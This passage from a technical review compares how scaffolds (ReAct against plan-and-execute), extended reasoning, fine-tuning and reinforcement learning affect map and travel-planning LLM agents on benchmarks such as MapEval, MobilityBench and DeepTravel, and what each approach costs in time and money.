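That conclusion doesn't fit their results for different models. GPT-4o mini got 156 of the 280 questions wrong. If four-fifths of those failures had been out of the model's control, a better model in the same scaffold could have fixed only about 32 of them, but GPT-5 answered 77 more questions correctly than GPT-4o mini.

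The paper doesn't name the model behind the 68 failures. They may have come from GPT-5's run, which had about 79 wrong answers, and the map service could well be the main obstacle for a strong model. If they came from a weaker model, its poorly written searches may have caused some of the "mismatched results", and a stronger model may write better ones.

### Planning once or after every result

MobilityBench allows a larger comparison because Song and colleagues ran the same 11 models with the same tools under both ReAct and plan-and-execute. The table shows how each model's final pass rate and input token count changed when it used ReAct instead of planning everything first.

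| Model | Pass rate with ReAct (points) | Input tokens with ReAct |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | +6.3 | +27% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | +6.1 | +1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | +5.8 | +24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +5.0 | +45% |
| Qwen3-32B | +3.3 | +14% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | +2.5 | +23% |
| GPT-5.2 | +2.1 | +20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.1 | +42% |
| GPT-4.1 | −1.7 | +39% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −3.6 | +56% |
| Qwen3-4B | −5.8 | +92% |

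ReAct did better for seven models and worse for four. On average, it scored 1.7 points higher and used 34% more input tokens (the paper's text gives 35%). Without Qwen3-4B, whose ReAct runs were unusually long, the increase in input tokens would be 29%.

Song and colleagues attribute ReAct's advantage to letting an agent adjust after each result, while an agent following a fixed plan can't respond to anything unexpected. That doesn't explain why four models did better with a fixed plan. Those four are among the five whose token use grew most under ReAct, so they may have made detours that a plan would have prevented. Claude Opus 4.5 used fewer tokens and was more accurate when it planned first.

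A developer therefore has to test both scaffolds with the model in question rather than rely on the averages. The type of request also matters, since plan-and-execute did best on routes with preferences. An agent could also write a plan and revise it only when a result contradicts it, but MobilityBench doesn't include such a scaffold.

Planning first can raise an agent's score but take longer. Angelidis and colleagues report that in DORA, the disaster-response test, Gemma 4 31B scored 54.41% when it wrote a plan and then executed it, compared with 51.17% in the benchmark's main results. The planning version took 2.2 times as long as ReAct. A third scaffold, ReWOO, which plans all its calls without seeing any results, scored 44.26%.

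### Extended reasoning

Song and colleagues tested thinking mode on 1,000 MobilityBench questions with four Qwen3 models using plan-and-execute. All four answered more questions correctly with thinking on, and Qwen3-30B-A3B gained the most, at 5.98 percentage points. Switching to ReAct improved that model's score on the full test by a similar amount.

We don't know whether the two gains would add together, because the experiment covered only plan-and-execute. A model that reasons longer might write a plan that rarely needs changing, leaving ReAct less to correct. Song and colleagues warn that the extra text makes thinking mode hard to use in a live service, but don't give the added delay in seconds.

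A larger model isn't a reliable substitute for more reasoning. Replacing Qwen3-30B-A3B with the much larger Qwen3-235B-A22B raised the pass rate by 3.6 points under plan-and-execute but only 0.04 points under ReAct. The paper's text reports a gain of 5.43%, which matches neither figure in its table.

### Training on examples

A developer can also train the backbone model. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example solutions. In MapEval's original experiments, fine-tuning on 97 of the benchmark's questions changed scores little, which isn't surprising with so few examples across several question types.

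Bao and colleagues had more success by training a model on the parts of a plan. They first fine-tuned Qwen-14B to identify the concepts in a question and their roles. Then they used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse outputs. Each pair contained a graph that met all five conditions and one that broke at least one of them.

| Training | Published score (%) |
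|---|---|
| None | 49.59 |
| DPO only | 55.13 |
| Fine-tuning only | 56.84 |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 60.58 |

The category scores imply that the full training added 29 correct answers out of 280. Thirteen were about single places, 13 about trips with several stops, two about routes and one about nearby places. Learning to write a valid plan evidently helped little with the questions that depend most on search terms, ranking and radius.

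The trained 14B model also beat the untrained Qwen2.5-72B, which scored 53.41% in the same scaffold, but scored well below GPT-5. The description of the training omits where the example questions came from. If they closely resembled MapEval's questions, the gain would be smaller on other tests.

### Reinforcement learning in a travel app

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. *DeepTravel* (Ning, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used this method to train a travel-planning agent for DiDi, a Chinese ride-hailing company. The agent has six tools, including place search and routing on DiDi's own map.

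In one study, researchers first fine-tuned Qwen3 models on about 1,000 successful trajectories from the much larger DeepSeek-R1. They then ran reinforcement learning on 500 requests, with eight attempts at each. DeepSeek-R1 also judged the attempts, first checking whether the itinerary was feasible in time and space and, if it was, comparing it with every tool result. An attempt earned a reward of 1 if it passed every check and 0 otherwise.

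The training signal for an attempt depends on how its reward *r* compares with the rest of the group:

```
signal = (r − average reward) / standard deviation

1 success, 7 failures:   success  (1 − 0.125) / 0.331 = +2.65
                         failure  (0 − 0.125) / 0.331 = −0.38
8 failures:              no difference between attempts, so no signal
```

The model therefore learns nothing from a request when all eight attempts fail. Ning and colleagues stored such requests and retried them after training had improved the model. The 8B model's score on hard requests with no special constraints fell from 20.24% to 8.81% without this step, and to 5.25% without the check against each tool result.

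| Model | Easy, no constraints (%) | Hard, no constraints (%) | Hard, with constraints (%) | Human rating (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 29.85 | 23.21 | 9.03 | 38 |
| Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned | 56.42 | 25.60 | 17.52 | 66 |
| Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned and reinforced | 69.34 | 29.17 | 35.75 | 82 |
| DeepSeek-R1, untrained | 45.55 | 26.00 | 27.09 | 72 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 10.95 | 4.76 | 5.35 | 26 |
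| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned and reinforced | 54.25 | 20.24 | 21.40 | 70 |

The first three score columns probably overstate the reinforced models' performance, because the judge that scored the test also provided the rewards used in their training. The other models were not trained with this judge's rewards. The judge agreed with human reviewers on 82% of 200 samples.

The human ratings avoid this problem. On these ratings, copying examples improved the 32B model by 28 points and reinforcement learning improved it by another 16. Every human rating is an even percentage, which suggests that reviewers read about 50 itineraries per model. If so, the reinforced model's lead over DeepSeek-R1 is only five itineraries.

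Ning and colleagues also report a pass rate of 82.58% in the live app over three months. They count an itinerary as passing only if it meets all seven of their criteria, so the pass rate can't be higher than the lowest score on any single criterion. But only 76.62% of itineraries satisfied users' personal requirements, so at least one of these figures must rest on a different sample or a looser definition.

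In one experiment, when a map agent trained on live services instead of stored responses, its calls succeeded less often and its reward didn't clearly improve. A sandbox that replays stored responses is therefore helpful for training as well as testing.

### Rewards for a nearly correct answer

Success on TravelPlanner, the test of planning trips within a budget, is also all or nothing. *Planner-R1* (2025) gives a success reward of 1 at the end of a run only if the plan has the right format and meets both common-sense constraints and the user's own. With this reward alone, an agent that got every stop right but slightly exceeded the budget would earn nothing. The paper argues that reward shaping, which adds credit for partial success, is an efficient way to train smaller models.

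Partial credit is easy to define for locations. In *Thinking with Map*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to work out where a photo was taken, using place search and map images from Amap and Google. The agent earned 1 point for an answer within 500 metres, 0.8 within 2 km, 0.6 within 10 km, and so on down to 0.1 within 750 km. If every attempt misses, an attempt that places the photo in the right city earns more than one that places it in the wrong country.

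The test used 1,901 hard photos, mostly ones that at least two of three strong models had placed more than 10 km from their true location.

| Agent | Within 500 m (%) | Within 25 km (%) | Within 750 km (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, no tools | 0.21 | 14.20 | 52.76 |
| The same model with map tools | 10.83 | 19.06 | 38.28 |
| With map tools and reinforcement learning | 12.33 | 31.62 | 67.17 |
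| With four attempts and a model that picks the best | 14.86 | 34.37 | 68.85 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with Google Search and Maps | 4.02 | 29.64 | 67.48 |

The map tools gave the untrained model nearly all of its precision, but they also made it more likely to choose a place hundreds of kilometres from the correct one. Ji and colleagues attribute these errors to misleading map results, such as wrong search matches. Reinforcement learning more than reversed this loss, raising accuracy within 750 km by 29 points, but it raised accuracy within 500 metres by only 1.5 points.

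The task starts from a photo, so the percentages don't carry over to text questions. The mechanism probably still applies, because an agent that trusts the first search result can end up in the wrong city whether it starts from a photo or from text. The training and test photos also came from the same collection, which may have given the trained agent an advantage over Gemini.

Training can also produce instructions that people can read. *ArenaFlow* (2026) describes an agent that learns reusable skills as written steps. In a skill for trips to scenic areas, the agent searches for each sight by its official full name, with the province, city and county, and then requests the whole driving route once, with all the stops. This addresses ambiguous names and missing legs. Developers can edit such a skill, and perhaps reuse it with another backbone model, which they can't do with changes to a model's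 weights.

### How much a stronger model leaves to gain

A scaffold is less useful if a newer model no longer makes the mistakes the scaffold prevents. In the tests by Hasan and colleagues, every scaffold's lead over ReAct shrank when they replaced GPT-3.5 Turbo with the stronger Qwen 2.5 72B. Chameleon's lead fell from 23 points to 11, and MapAgent's from 39 to 29. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.00% on MapEval-API as a plain ReAct agent, only two points less than GPT-3.5 Turbo scored with the full MapAgent scaffold.

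Methods that share a general approach can also produce very different results. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered about 100 of the 280 answerable questions correctly in Spatial-Agent (36%), far fewer than its results in MapAgent or even Chameleon would suggest. All three methods plan before they answer, so the difference must come from something else, such as their tools, their prompts or the way the researchers ran the test.

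Bao and colleagues published GPT-5's score with Spatial-Agent but not with plain ReAct, so we can't tell how much the graph and templates contributed. They may have added very little, since GPT-5 can plan and check its steps without them.

Better tools seem to remain more useful than better plans as models get stronger. GPT-6 Luna is far stronger than the models in the MapEval comparisons, yet its accuracy on LimoBench was about half as high with a set of tools that lacked several operations. The photo test also supports this view. The trained agent led Gemini 3 Pro by 8.3 points within 500 metres, but the untrained model with the same map tools already led by 6.8 points.

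Specialised training can also remain useful when a test has rules that general models are rarely trained on. For example, Wu and colleagues' small trained model did far better on TravelPlanner than the much larger Kimi K2.5. But these comparisons are between a small model with specialised training and a large one without it. None of these studies trained the strong model too, so they don't show how much the training would add to it.

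### Cost and delay

Training is a large upfront cost. For the 32B travel model, Ning and colleagues used 32 Nvidia H800 processors for about 30 hours per hundred training steps, or about 960 processor-hours. At an assumed $3 per processor-hour, that would be about $2,900, not counting the judge's computing time or the cost of having people check 500 requests by hand. Developers would have to repeat the training for a new backbone model.

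The trained model took about 25 seconds to produce an itinerary in the app, roughly 90 seconds less than DeepSeek-R1. A busy service could recover the training cost quickly, but a developer with a few hundred users might do better to pay for a stronger general model.

Scaffolds make every question slower and more expensive to answer. In the tests by Bao and colleagues with GPT-4o mini, answers without tools took 0.6 seconds. Spatial-Agent took 7.5 to 10.9 seconds, depending on the type of question, which is similar to ReAct's time. It used about 25% more input tokens than ReAct and twice as many output tokens, but cost only $0.0022 per question.

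That figure leaves out the map service, which can cost much more than a cheap model. Google's agent tools cost $7 per 1,000 requests after the free allowance, so a single map request costs about three times as much as all of Spatial-Agent's text for one question. A scaffold that uses more tokens to avoid one unnecessary map call can therefore save money.

Composite tools can hide this cost. Hasan and colleagues report an average of two Google Maps calls per question for MapAgent, but in the Wellington example one call to the Trip Tool returned details for three places and travel times for six directed pairs. If the tool makes a separate request for each, that call takes nine requests and costs 6.3 cents at the same price. The published average probably counts calls to MapAgent's own tools, so a developer should measure the requests that the map service bills.
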